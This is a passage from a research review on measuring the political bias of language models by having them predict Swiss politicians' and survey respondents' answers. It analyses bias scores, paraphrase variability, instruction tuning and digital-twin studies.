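The effect of an earlier answer also differs between models. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 models pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is a game. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "yes" or "no" and measured the effect on the second. Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 17 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 6 in the 70B version. Surprisingly, both models leaned away from their first answer more often than towards it. A first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely in only 19% of pairs for the 8B model and 36% for the 70B model.

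In the three base models that Armstrong tested, a first "yes" made a second more likely in 63% to 93% of pairs, compared with 44% to 52% in their instruction-tuned versions. This could distort comparisons between base and tuned models, because the same last answer could raise the base model's prediction and lower the tuned model's, and the difference would look like a change of stance. However, Armstrong used only one earlier answer, and the last answer's effect may be weaker when fifty-nine others come before it.

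The grouping of questions may also matter. *CAPE* (2025) gave models a personality test while keeping their earlier answers in the prompt. Question order hardly changed the profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but it considerably changed those of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, especially when all the questions about one trait came together. Smartvote's questionnaire also groups its questions by topic.

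Another possible source of label bias is the instruction before each question, which always asks for "yes" or "no" in that order. According to *QSTN*, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same survey option over twenty times as often when it came last in the list as when it came first. If "yes or no" works like a list of options, the instruction favours "no". Braun (2025), whose prompts also named "yes" first, found a tendency towards "no" in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. In English, turning a choice between two descriptions into a yes-or-no question raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203% in five models. Four of the five still gave more noes when the question began "Do you disagree", although "no" then meant agreement. The questions concerned legal texts and came without examples, so the size of the effect may be different here. Swapping the two words in half the prompts would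 easily test whether their order matters, but Haller and colleagues varied only the wording of the target question.

### Answering in sequence

Most of this research comes from classification tasks, but *QSTN* used survey questions. It simulated 7,530 respondents to an American election survey, describing each by characteristics such as age, income and party. Ten models then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 100, how warmly each person felt towards sixteen groups. The models received the questions in separate prompts, one after another in a single conversation, or all at once.

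In the single conversation, nine of the ten models came closer to the real distribution of answers within groups of respondents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average distance fell from 14.7 to 14.2 points, and to 13.6 when all the questions came at once. Its average error for individual respondents hardly changed (17.9, 18.2 and 17.7 points). The earlier answers in these conversations were the model's own predictions, so they added no information about the respondent, but they still shifted the overall balance of the model's answers, which a bias score measures.

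This is a reason not to save money by predicting the answers to several target questions in one prompt. *SCBO* (2026) proposes such batching for simulated surveys, partly because later predictions can then draw on earlier ones. That may be useful for imitating a respondent, but when measuring stance it would let an error on one target question affect the next.

*QSTN* also advises against reading survey answers from token probabilities, which is the method Questionnaire Modeling uses. The evidence for this advice is mixed. Compared with having the model choose an option, reading the first token's probabilities matched people's answers much less closely in two German surveys, about as closely in an American election survey, and slightly more closely in a Pew survey.

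Kang found that in an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters, most of the probabilities were above 99% or below 1% for 17 of 18 pairs of survey questions. Probabilities this extreme can't represent mild preferences, so rewording a question either changes nothing or reverses the answer completely. This may be why zero-shot variability rises with size among the Llama models, although *QSTN* found larger models more robust. In that study, paraphrasing left 66% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers fully stable, compared with 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. A confident model can change its answer less often and still have a larger standard deviation, because each change is a jump between nearly 0% and nearly 100%.

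### Equal steadiness, opposite scores

Haller and colleagues found that real and random answers could give similar variability but quite different bias scores. In some cases the sign changed, including for the base version of Llama 70B on the environment and the 405B model on the free market. Those scores were only +4.5 and +2.1 with real answers, so a modest shift was enough to reverse them.

This can happen, for example, with a hypothetical model that ignores the target question and repeats the last answer in the prompt. Rewording the target question has no effect on this model, so paraphrase variability is zero with real or random answers. If 45% of respondents agreed with the target statement and 30% said yes to the last question before it, the model given real answers predicts yes for 30% of respondents, and its bias score is −15. With random answers, the last one is "yes" about half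 the time, so the score is about +5.

Real models do more than copy, but the same reasoning applies. Low variability across paraphrases doesn't show how much the score depends on the answers that come before the target question. Random answers also break the link between a respondent's views and the prediction, leaving only the model's default leaning and any label bias the prompt creates, both of which can be stable.

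### When a steady score is a wrong one

Test designers distinguish reliability (getting the same result again) from validity (measuring what the test is supposed to measure). The base version of OLMo gives reliable results, but not valid ones. With real answers in the prompt, its average variability is 1.9 points, the lowest of any model, but it always answers "no", to statements from the left and the right alike. Haller and colleagues note that it stopped always answering "no" when they shortened the prompt. That suggests that the model could not handle sixty examples, and its scores are weak evidence of its politics.

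The average is above zero mainly because of the parenting statement, where the figure is 9.5. Missing predictions probably caused this, as they would have removed different respondents from the calculation for different paraphrases.

The instruction-tuned OLMo had the largest apparent gain in steadiness in the experiment, from 37.4 points in zero-shot probing to 11.7 with real answers. But much of that gain came from giving the same answer almost every time, since the model answered "no" in 1,156 of 1,222 cases.

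Paraphrase variability can also be low because a model's predictions all stay near 50%. The base version of Llama 70B has a variability of only 4.3 points, compared with 14.5 for its tuned version, but its predicted probabilities of "yes" average 55%, with a standard deviation of just 9 points across all respondents and target questions. For the 405B model that standard deviation is 46 points, so its variability of 11.5 points is small compared with how much its predictions differ between cases. Paraphrase variability is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much the predictions differ from one respondent to another.

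If steadiness were the only aim, averaging a model's answers over paraphrased prompts would also achieve it, with less computation. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) does this in a benchmark based on the World Values Survey, and also corrects for the model's preference among the answer options. The same averaging would work for the Swiss statements. The 405B model's zero-shot answers vary by 30.1 points from one paraphrase to another, but their average over all fifty would have a standard error of only about 4.3 points, again assuming a fair sample of wordings. That is well below the 11.5 points for a Questionnaire Modeling score from a single wording, and averaging takes fifty short prompts instead of some 175 long ones. However, it would not work for base models that don't answer "yes" or "no" without examples, or show how a model responds to people's views.

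## What did the first study find?

Haller and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 7B, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, and GPT-3.5. In the Llama family, larger models predicted the politicians' answers better and had smaller bias scores. The other results depended heavily on the statement.

The politicians were almost evenly divided on four of the seven value statements and heavily favored one side on two. The paper reports the size of the majority on each statement, and the bias scores show which side the majority took.

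| Short name | Statement, paraphrased | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| State security | The innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures | 45.4% |
| Free market | A free market benefits everyone in the long term | 62.0% |
| Redistribution | The state must even out income and wealth | 47.7% |
| Parenting | A child does best with one parent at home full-time | 29.9% |
| Digitalisation | Digitalisation brings significantly more opportunities than risks | 88.9% |
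| Punishing criminals | Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | 48.9% |
| Environment | Stronger environmental protection is needed even if it limits growth | 52.0% |

Always giving the majority's answer would be right 61.6% of the time, averaged over the seven statements. The next table compares the models with that baseline. Absolute bias is the average of the seven bias scores, ignoring their signs. The last column shows each model's average probability of "yes" over all predictions. The matching figure for the politicians is 53.6%.

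| Model | Accuracy | Absolute bias | Predicted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 48.8% | 12.8 | 57.8% |
| Llama 8B tuned | 64.1% | 28.7 | 44.4% |
| Llama 70B base | 54.5% | 9.2 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B tuned | 83.9% | 9.4 | 50.4% |
| Llama 405B tuned | 88.8% | 5.0 | 51.6% |
| OLMo base | 35.1% | 50.8 | 0.0% |
| OLMo tuned | 37.1% | 46.0 | 9.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 30.8 | 50.1% |

Only the tuned 70B and 405B models clearly beat the baseline. GPT-3.5 matched it exactly on five of the seven statements, evidently because it gave the same answer for nearly every politician on each of those five. Haller and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 not to follow earlier answers too closely, so that users could not lead it into politically extreme replies.

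Both base Llama models were right for more than 77% of politicians on redistribution and the environment, but for only 15% to 31% on state security, parenting and punishing criminals. Accuracy that low is worse than guessing, and it means the models predicted "yes" more often for the politicians who disagreed than for those who agreed. Perhaps they went by how often each politician had said yes. More of the sixty policy questions propose things the left favours, such as a minimum wage, than things the right favours, so left-wing politicians probably said yes more often. Predicting "yes" for them works on redistribution and fails on punishing criminals. This explanation is a guess, but *Calibrate Before Use* found a similar preference for frequent answers in GPT-3.

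### Does instruction tuning reverse the bias?

Haller and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can change the direction of bias. The table gives bias scores for five statements, with accuracy in brackets.

| Statement | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned | 405B tuned | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security | +12.3 (30.8%) | +31.5 (45.4%) | +8.2 (26.5%) | 0.0 (71.9%) | −19.8 (67.0%) | −45.2 (54.6%) |
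| Parenting | +17.7 (15.2%) | −28.9 (70.1%) | +21.0 (22.0%) | −26.5 (70.1%) | +2.2 (90.2%) | −28.8 (70.1%) |
| Digitalisation | −26.8 (74.9%) | −73.1 (15.2%) | −23.5 (88.3%) | +0.9 (88.9%) | +6.8 (88.3%) | +5.4 (88.9%) |
| Punishing criminals | −3.6 (22.4%) | −26.4 (72.4%) | −2.9 (24.1%) | −18.8 (83.9%) | −1.9 (93.1%) | −46.2 (51.1%) |
| Environment | +13.1 (81.4%) | +30.6 (66.7%) | +4.5 (77.4%) | +10.8 (88.7%) | −1.3 (94.4%) | +41.9 (52.5%) |

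Three models came in both versions, which gives 21 comparisons across the seven statements. The sign of the bias changed in four of them, but two of those are weak cases. On the free market, the 8B model went from +6.9 to −6.9, but the tuned version's score on that statement had a standard deviation of 22.5 points across rewordings. On digitalisation, the 70B model went from −23.5 to +0.9, so its bias disappeared rather than reversed.

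The other two are the 8B and 70B models on parenting, where the change is large. Before tuning, the models' average probabilities of "yes" were 48% and 51%, while 30% of politicians agreed. After tuning, the averages were 1% and 3%. The tuned models' accuracy of 70.1% equals the share of politicians who disagreed, as it would if the models had predicted "no" for everyone. Tuning therefore replaced an undecided average with a near-universal "no", which is not quite a switch from one firm position to the opposite one.

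Haller and colleagues describe the effect of tuning on most questions as moderate or small. That description fits the 70B model, whose median change was 8.2 points, better than the 8B model, with a median change of 19.2 points.

The paper's discussion of state security does not match its table. According to the text, tuning flipped the bias on this statement, but in the table none of the three models changed sign. The text also describes a strong bias against the statement in both the tuned 70B model and the 405B model, while the table gives 0.0 and −19.8. The table appears to be right. The 70B model's predictions, calculated from its seven printed scores, average 50.4% "yes", which matches the overall figure printed separately. A score of −45 on state security would have lowered that average to about 44%. The same check supports the table on a smaller disagreement. The text describes the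 8B base model as positive on every statement except digitalisation, but in the table it was also slightly negative on punishing criminals.

Other measures give little sign of reversals. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on the speeches and programmes of political parties. The parties ranked much the same in base and tuned versions of the same model, including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Texts by social democrats were generally the easiest to predict and those by nationalists the hardest. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances of OLMo 3, a later generation of OLMo, at several stages of training. The stances kept the same direction throughout and differed only in strength. Neither study examined parenting as the Swiss statement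 does, so a reversal on that issue remains possible.

### Are larger models less biased?

Among the tuned Llama models, average absolute bias falls from 28.7 at 8B to 9.4 at 70B and 5.0 at 405B. Part of the first drop is due to the 8B model's very large score on digitalisation, but without that statement the averages are still 21.3, 10.9 and 4.7. The difference between the two base models is small, 12.8 against 9.2.

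The trend is less regular on individual statements. On four of the seven, the scores shrink with each increase in model size. On state security, the smallest model scores +31.5, the middle one 0.0 and the largest −19.8, so the largest is further from the politicians than the middle one, in the opposite direction from the smallest. The trend also comes from a single model family. GPT-3.5, which Haller and colleagues put at about 175 billion parameters, has a higher average score than the tuned 8B Llama.

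For the 405B model, five of the seven scores are within one printed standard error of zero. Standard errors that account for pairing are smaller, but the same five scores are still within two of them. The exceptions are state security and digitalisation, the two statements where rewording also changed this model's score most.

Asking models directly can give the opposite trend. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave open-weight models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice application, without answered examples. It placed each model on a scale from the centre of the German parliament (0%) to its leftmost party (100%). Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and larger ones 22%. However, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found no large effect of size among open instruction-tuned models. The Swiss and German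 results can both be true, because a model may have a strong leaning of its own and still follow the views in a prompt. Haller and colleagues caution that the large models' low scores don't rule out bias when no context is given.

### How closely do accuracy and bias go together?

The eight models and seven statements give 56 pairs of an accuracy figure and an absolute bias score. Haller and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 across these pairs. A correlation of −1 would mean that bias falls in a straight line as accuracy rises, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation. When each statement was analysed separately, the correlation was significant only for redistribution, digitalisation and the environment.

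With eight models per statement, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.71 to be significant, so a nonsignificant result could reflect too little data. But the correlations recalculated from the printed scores do differ between statements. They are about −0.97 or stronger on the three significant statements, −0.47 on the free market, −0.39 on state security, and practically zero on parenting and punishing criminals. The overall figure of −0.63 therefore describes few of the statements well.

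The base Llama models are much of the reason for this. On punishing criminals, the 70B base model gave the wrong answer for three-quarters of the politicians but had a bias score of only −2.9, because its low-confidence errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The tuned OLMo gave the right answer for half of them but had a bias score of −48.8, because it always answered no.

OLMo also strengthens the overall correlation because it has both very low accuracy and very large bias on several statements. Without the two OLMo versions, the correlation over the remaining 42 pairs is −0.42. The significance test also overstates the evidence for the original correlation, because it treats the 56 pairs as independent even though they come from only eight models, some of which are versions of one another.

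Haller and colleagues accept that their bias score cannot be fully separated from accuracy, but argue that low accuracy does not make the bias analysis less reliable, since a model that understands the questions only superficially can still be biased. Their argument holds if bias means any systematic departure from the respondents' answers, but it is harder to defend if the score is supposed to measure political stance.

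### Are the scores liberal or conservative?

Haller and colleagues tested whether the scores add up to a political leaning by labelling a "yes" to each statement as liberal or conservative and plotting the scores on one axis. For example, agreeing that punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them counts as conservative, so a negative score on that statement counts as liberal. Only GPT-3.5 had a mostly liberal bias. The other models showed no systematic lean in either direction, so the researchers concluded that the scores may not generalise to political bias as a whole.

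GPT-3.5 overestimated agreement with the free market by 29.4 points, a conservative error in the American sense. But it erred in the liberal direction on other topics, overestimating support for redistribution by 19.1 points and for the environment by 41.9, and underestimating agreement on state security, parenting and punishing criminals.

An average over the statements has to allow for their uneven mix. Leaving out digitalisation, which neither side clearly owns, four of the remaining six are conservative and two liberal. A model that always answers "no" would look about 14 points liberal on a plain average, and the tuned OLMo, which nearly does so, comes out at just that. One remedy is to average the liberal and the conservative statements separately and take half the difference:

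$$\text{Liberal lean} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\overline{B}_{\text{liberal}} - \overline{B}_{\text{conservative}}\right)$$

where each $\overline{B}$ is the average bias score on statements of that kind. An overall preference for "yes" or "no" then largely cancels. On this measure GPT-3.5 leans 26.6 points to the liberal side and the 405B model 1.6. The 8B model moves from 1.5 before tuning to 12.4 after it, and the 70B model from −1.4 to 9.1.

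Tuning seems to have moved both Llama models in the liberal direction, by 10 or 11 points, even though few individual scores changed sign. The parenting statement accounts for about half of this. Without it, the shifts are between 5 and 6 points, which is small given how far rewording can move a single score. Still, *Only a Little to the Left* found a similar pattern with a different questionnaire. Its base models were close to neutral, though with wide uncertainty, tuning moved models significantly to the left, and the version of GPT-3.5 that Haller and colleagues used had a large bias. Six statements can't establish a general leaning, but it is less clear than the original conclusion suggests that models other than GPT-3.5 have no systematic lean.

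### Has anyone applied the method to newer models?

No bias scores for newer models appear to have been published. The closest work is *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), by Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, who wanted to build models that answer as a particular person would. They used Haller and colleagues' prompt as a baseline for their own training methods. Their Swiss data came from 18 candidates in the same 2023 Smartvote questionnaire, three from each of six parties, with twelve policy questions held back for testing. The prompt contained the candidate's answers to other questions on the same topic, so it was much shorter than the original.

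Llama 3.1 8B predicted 63.9% of the held-back answers correctly. Two models from 2025 did somewhat better, with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B at 66.1% and Mistral's Magistral 24B at 71.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the seven value statements. Berdoz and colleagues report no bias scores, but they found that their own trained models, on average, placed the candidates closer to the centre-right and more conservative than they were.

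The Swiss evidence on current models comes from asking them directly. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* tested 66 models released up to early 2026, and all of them fell in a narrow centre-left region when they gave their own answers to the Smartvote questions. Nobody has shown whether their predictions for individual politicians would err in the same direction.

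## How well do models predict a person's answers from earlier ones?

The largest Llama model correctly predicted nearly nine in ten of the Swiss politicians' answers. Models have been far less accurate for ordinary people in similar studies, which usually aimed to simulate survey respondents or personalise assistants. This affects how to interpret a bias score, because a model that misuses the answers in its prompt can get the average wrong for reasons unrelated to its stance.

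### Predicting one opinion from others

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on the Pew surveys in OpinionQA. For 100 people on each of 15 topics, they set aside a fifth of the person's answers as background and had the model predict the rest. Without any information about the person, the model picked the exact option 43% of the time. Adding demographic details and political ideology raised this to 47%. The eight background answers closest in subject to the new question raised it to 52% by themselves, and to 54% when combined with demographics and ideology. Combining demographics and ideology with all the background answers, up to 16, gave only 51%, so the less relevant answers seem to have reduced accuracy. Questionnaire Modeling puts all sixty policy answers in the prompt, whether or not they are relevant to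 the new question.

A model could do well on such a test by copying the answer to a nearly identical question. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) checked for this by having 376 American adults rate their agreement with 64 statements on a wide range of topics, using a five-point scale. The researchers then gave GPT-4o one statement with an answer and had it predict the same person's answer to another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible first answer, and used the predictions to calculate how strongly GPT-4o linked each pair. Its correlations closely tracked those in the human answers (r = 0.77), and did so almost as well for pairs with little similarity in wording (r = 0.72). GPT-4o had evidently learned which opinions go together, even on subjects as different as climate policy and guns.

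GPT-4o did less well with individuals. Given a person's answers to the eight most similar statements, it predicted their exact answer to the next one 45.2% of the time, compared with 29.4% by chance. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 49.6% from the same eight answers. The random forest was trained on other respondents' answers to the target statement, which GPT-4o was not given, so a gap of 4.4 points is respectable. But even the random forest was wrong about half the time.

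GPT-4o also overestimated how strongly answers are linked. The real correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, most of them near the middle, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. This is partly because each GPT-4o correlation is calculated from five predictions, one for each possible first answer, without the variation between people that weakens real correlations. If the predictions were 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the first answer rose from 1 to 5, the correlation would be 0.87, although the prediction rose by only one point. The close match at r = 0.77 is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o gets the direction and ranking of the links right, but not that it gets their size right.

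### How exaggerated links shift an average

A model can get a bias score just by exaggerating how strongly one answer predicts another. Suppose 70% of respondents want lower taxes, and 60% of them agree with the target statement, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 54% agree. A model that exaggerates the link might predict 90% agreement for people who want lower taxes and 10% for the others. Its average prediction would be 66%, giving a bias score of +12. A model that ignored the tax answer and predicted 50% for everyone would score −4.

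These two models differ only in how strongly they use the tax answer. For this kind of error,

$$\text{Bias} = (k-1)\,\beta\,(\bar x - x_0)$$

Here $\beta$ is the real difference in agreement between the two groups (0.2), $k$ is the factor by which the model multiplies it (4 for the exaggerating model, 0 for the other), $\bar x$ is the share of respondents who want lower taxes (0.7), and $x_0$ is the share at which the errors would cancel (0.5). If respondents were evenly split on taxes, both models would score zero. Personalization accuracy does not reveal the exaggeration, because it does not change which answer is more likely.

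In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026), three models predicted the vaccine views of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, from each person's sex, age, education, income, religion and party. Only 4% of the respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would. Claude may have exaggerated the link between party and vaccine attitudes, since its average error was 1.62 points on the five-point scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. This gap fits an exaggerated link better than general scepticism about vaccines, which is how the result would look if read as a bias score. GPT-5.4-mini erred the other way and predicted that all 340 people would agree.

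### Twins with 500 answers each

Models might predict a person's answers better if they knew more about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as real people. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one American's answers to more than 500 questions covering demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

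| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's 500 earlier answers and had it answer new questions as that person's "twin". They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014 compared with using no personal data, but there was no statistically detectable gain over using demographics. They did more to improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too, but at 0.197 it was still weak. On average, the twins' mean answer was 0.352 standard deviations from the human mean, which Peng and colleagues estimate is about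 the error from surveying ten people.

Of the alternatives that Peng and colleagues tried, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero did best overall, with a correlation of only 0.232. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted each person's history in the prompt into background, ways of deciding and preferences, which raised the accuracy of two small GPT-5.4 models by only about 1.2 percentage points.

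Some studies of digital twins report much higher correlations because they calculate them across questions for one person. A twin can score well on that measure by giving the answers most people give. Questionnaire Modeling needs the correlation across people for one question, where a high correlation is harder to achieve. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports medium to large correlations across questions, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30 on 17 reasoning and decision tasks.

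A likely reason the Swiss predictions were so accurate is that elected politicians belong to parties, whose members tend to agree on many issues. Sixty policy answers can reveal a politician's party, and the party's position is then a good guide to the remaining answer. The ease of political questions is a less likely explanation, because Peng and colleagues found lower correlations in politics than in other areas. If party membership is the reason, the same method would be less accurate with a sample of voters, and errors such as exaggerated links would make up more of the bias score.

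### The twins' ideological errors

The average gap between the twins' answers and people's answers is the same kind of measure as a bias score, although most of the questions used scales instead of yes or no. The mega-study's section on ideological bias is therefore the closest thing to a set of bias scores for a broad sample of Americans. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to consider people fair and trustworthy, more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm, found targeted online advertising less intrusive, and gave lower ratings to ideas that came from humans. Peng and colleagues describe the twins as "pro-human" and "pro-technology".

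Those labels don't correspond exactly to left and right, and the evidence for them is exploratory. Peng and colleagues planned 31 broad comparisons in advance but had no hypotheses about the direction of the errors, and they picked out the ideological ones afterwards. Some of the gaps may have other causes. The twins tended to give socially desirable answers, which could explain why they expressed trust in other people and willingness to pay for healthcare.

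A gap between the twins' answers and people's can also come from knowledge rather than a stance. In a test of whether an irrelevant number would sway people's estimates of how many countries Africa has, Zhang and Ma found that twins running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases, so their average would differ from the human average.

Peng and colleagues also argue that the twins stay too close to the underlying model. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to GPT-4.1's answers without personal data (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the real person's answers (0.252). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a best guess from incomplete information should vary less than the truth, and even an ideal predictor would miss much of what is particular to each person. The predictions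 of the conventional statistical model that Huang and Lee used for comparison also varied less than the real answers. Narrow predictions lead to a bias score only when they centre on the wrong value, and the average shift of 0.352 standard deviations is better evidence of that.

### Does instruction tuning help?

Haller and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the average accuracy of the 8B and 70B Llama models by 15 and 29 points. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found mostly the opposite. They studied in-context steerability, or how far a model changes its predictions to fit the views or other data in its prompt. Their collection of more than 90 tasks includes predicting individuals' survey answers, preferences between chatbot replies, and numbers from an unknown distribution. In 76 comparisons of a base model with its tuned version, tuning significantly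 lowered accuracy 35 times and raised it 7 times. Two of those seven gains were in predicting preferences between chatbot replies, which is close to what developers tune models for.

The table shows results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The models received up to 21 of a person's earlier answers.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
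|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, averaged over answers, so lower is better. Gemma's loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 after tuning, which means the typical probability it gave to the actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Its accuracy barely changed, so the tuned model was wrong about as often as before but far more confident when it was wrong.

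The most likely reason the two studies disagree is the prompt format. Haller and colleagues gave the base models a chat layout, with special tokens around every message. Sorensen and colleagues gave them plain text with labels such as "Input" and "Output", and gave each tuned model whichever of three layouts worked best for it. When Sorensen and colleagues later adapted the chat layouts for their own training, they had to copy the special tokens' values from the tuned models, because the base models had no trained values for them. A Swiss prompt contains well over a hundred such tokens, which the base models had probably never learned to use.

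The Swiss gains support this. About three-quarters of the 70B model's improvement came from the three statements on which its base version had done worse than guessing, which looks more like trouble with the task than a lack of political knowledge. Running the base models again with plain text would be an easy way to test this, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Both studies report accuracy, so the difference between accuracy and loss cannot explain their conflicting results. However, the same tuning could look good on accuracy and bad on loss. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 84% of the time and always 99% confident has an average loss of about 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each answer a 50% probability. The tuned 70B model was right about 84% of the time, so it might have a higher loss than its base version if it was similarly overconfident.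 The bias score also depends on the model's confidence.

The choice of respondents may also matter. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish steerability from using examples to draw out what a model has already learned. On eight datasets where examples serve that second purpose, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Predicting a Swiss politician's answers may depend heavily on what the model has already learned, because it can identify the party and use what it learned in training about the party's positions. Predicting an ordinary person's answers plausibly depends more on adjusting to an unfamiliar mix of views, but no one has tested the same models on both politicians and voters.

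The Swiss gains come from only two Llama models and seven statements, and Sorensen and colleagues have broader evidence, so the gains should not be taken to show that tuning helps in general. The format problem also affects the bias scores, because if the base models could not process the layout correctly, a change in score after tuning may have little to do with stance. Further training does not necessarily reduce steerability. Sorensen and colleagues trained the same three base models on many sets of answers, each from a single source, often one person. On the World Values Survey, all three trained models had lower loss than the original base models and were at least as accurate.

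### Better for individuals, worse on average

Huang and Lee found that choosing the prompt that best predicts individuals does not always give a more trustworthy bias score. They tried six versions of their prompt, changing its style and the position of the person's party. They measured agreement with individuals by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the overall distribution, they measured how far people would have to move along the answer scale, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one.

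On a question about confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, a formal prompt listing the person's details raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement by 0.046 but moved its predictions 0.036 scale points further from the real distribution. The same prompt moved the predictions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to that distribution. Claude's agreement rose because its predictions became more spread out, and its squared errors grew slightly. These effects are small and come from a single question, and the prompts contained personal characteristics rather than earlier answers.

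In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained models on complete questionnaires from an international survey of teachers and a European survey of values. Models given the preceding answers reproduced the links between questions much better than models given one question at a time, but matched the overall distribution for each question less well in 11 of 12 settings. At test time, the preceding answers were the model's own predictions, so errors could build up from question to question. This cannot happen in Questionnaire Modeling, where all the earlier answers are real.

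Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, had models predict overall survey results directly, without simulating individuals. They express a model's error as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally informative. For yes-or-no questions, their definition comes to

$$r = \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average of } \text{Bias}^2}$$

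where $p$ is the real share of yes answers and Bias is the model's estimate minus $p$. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, all conducted after the models' training, the best model was Claude Fable 5.2, worth 31 people. On a question that splits 60 to 40, this corresponds to a typical error of about 9 percentage points.

Claude Fable 5.2 estimated survey results much more accurately when its prompt included real results from the same survey. With the results of three other questions, its estimates were as accurate as a sample of 38.5 people, and with half the survey, about 29 questions, they were as accurate as a sample of 50.5. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped, so the benefit came mostly from the survey itself rather than from recent news. The model was estimating overall percentages, not one person's answers, but this shows that current models can use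 survey context to correct their estimates.

Applying the same formula to the seven Swiss bias scores gives about 2 people for the tuned Llama 8B, 13 for the 70B and 34 for the 405B. Most of the 405B model's error comes from the statement on state security. Leaving that statement out would raise the 405B's figure to about 210, so seven statements are too few for a stable estimate.

Bang and colleagues also found that models make many of the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points on their older survey questions, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models barely improved on the best one. A bias score that many models share may therefore reflect something missing from the public record, such as a recent change in opinion. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same question removes any error they share, so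 the difference is better evidence about either model.

### The score as a correction

Statisticians have a use for the bias score that does not depend on what causes it. Suppose that a model predicts the answers of a large group of people, and that a smaller random sample from the same population has also answered the question. The bias score in the sample estimates the model's average error, and subtracting it from the average prediction in the large group gives a corrected estimate:

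$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j - \text{Bias}$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the large group. This is the basic form of a technique known by the title of the paper that introduced it, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), where the measure of the model's error is called the rectifier. The idea continues an older tradition of combining a survey with a model's predictions, as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains.

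The correction removes the average error even if the model is badly biased, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the model can tell people apart. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the largest possible reduction in variance as

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predictions and answers across people, and $n$ is the number of people who answered. With the mega-study's correlation of about 0.2 and a very large group of predictions, 100 real answers would be worth about 104. For the 405B Llama model on the free-market statement, an accuracy of 95% implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 if its predictions were confident, and 100 answers would be worth about 500.

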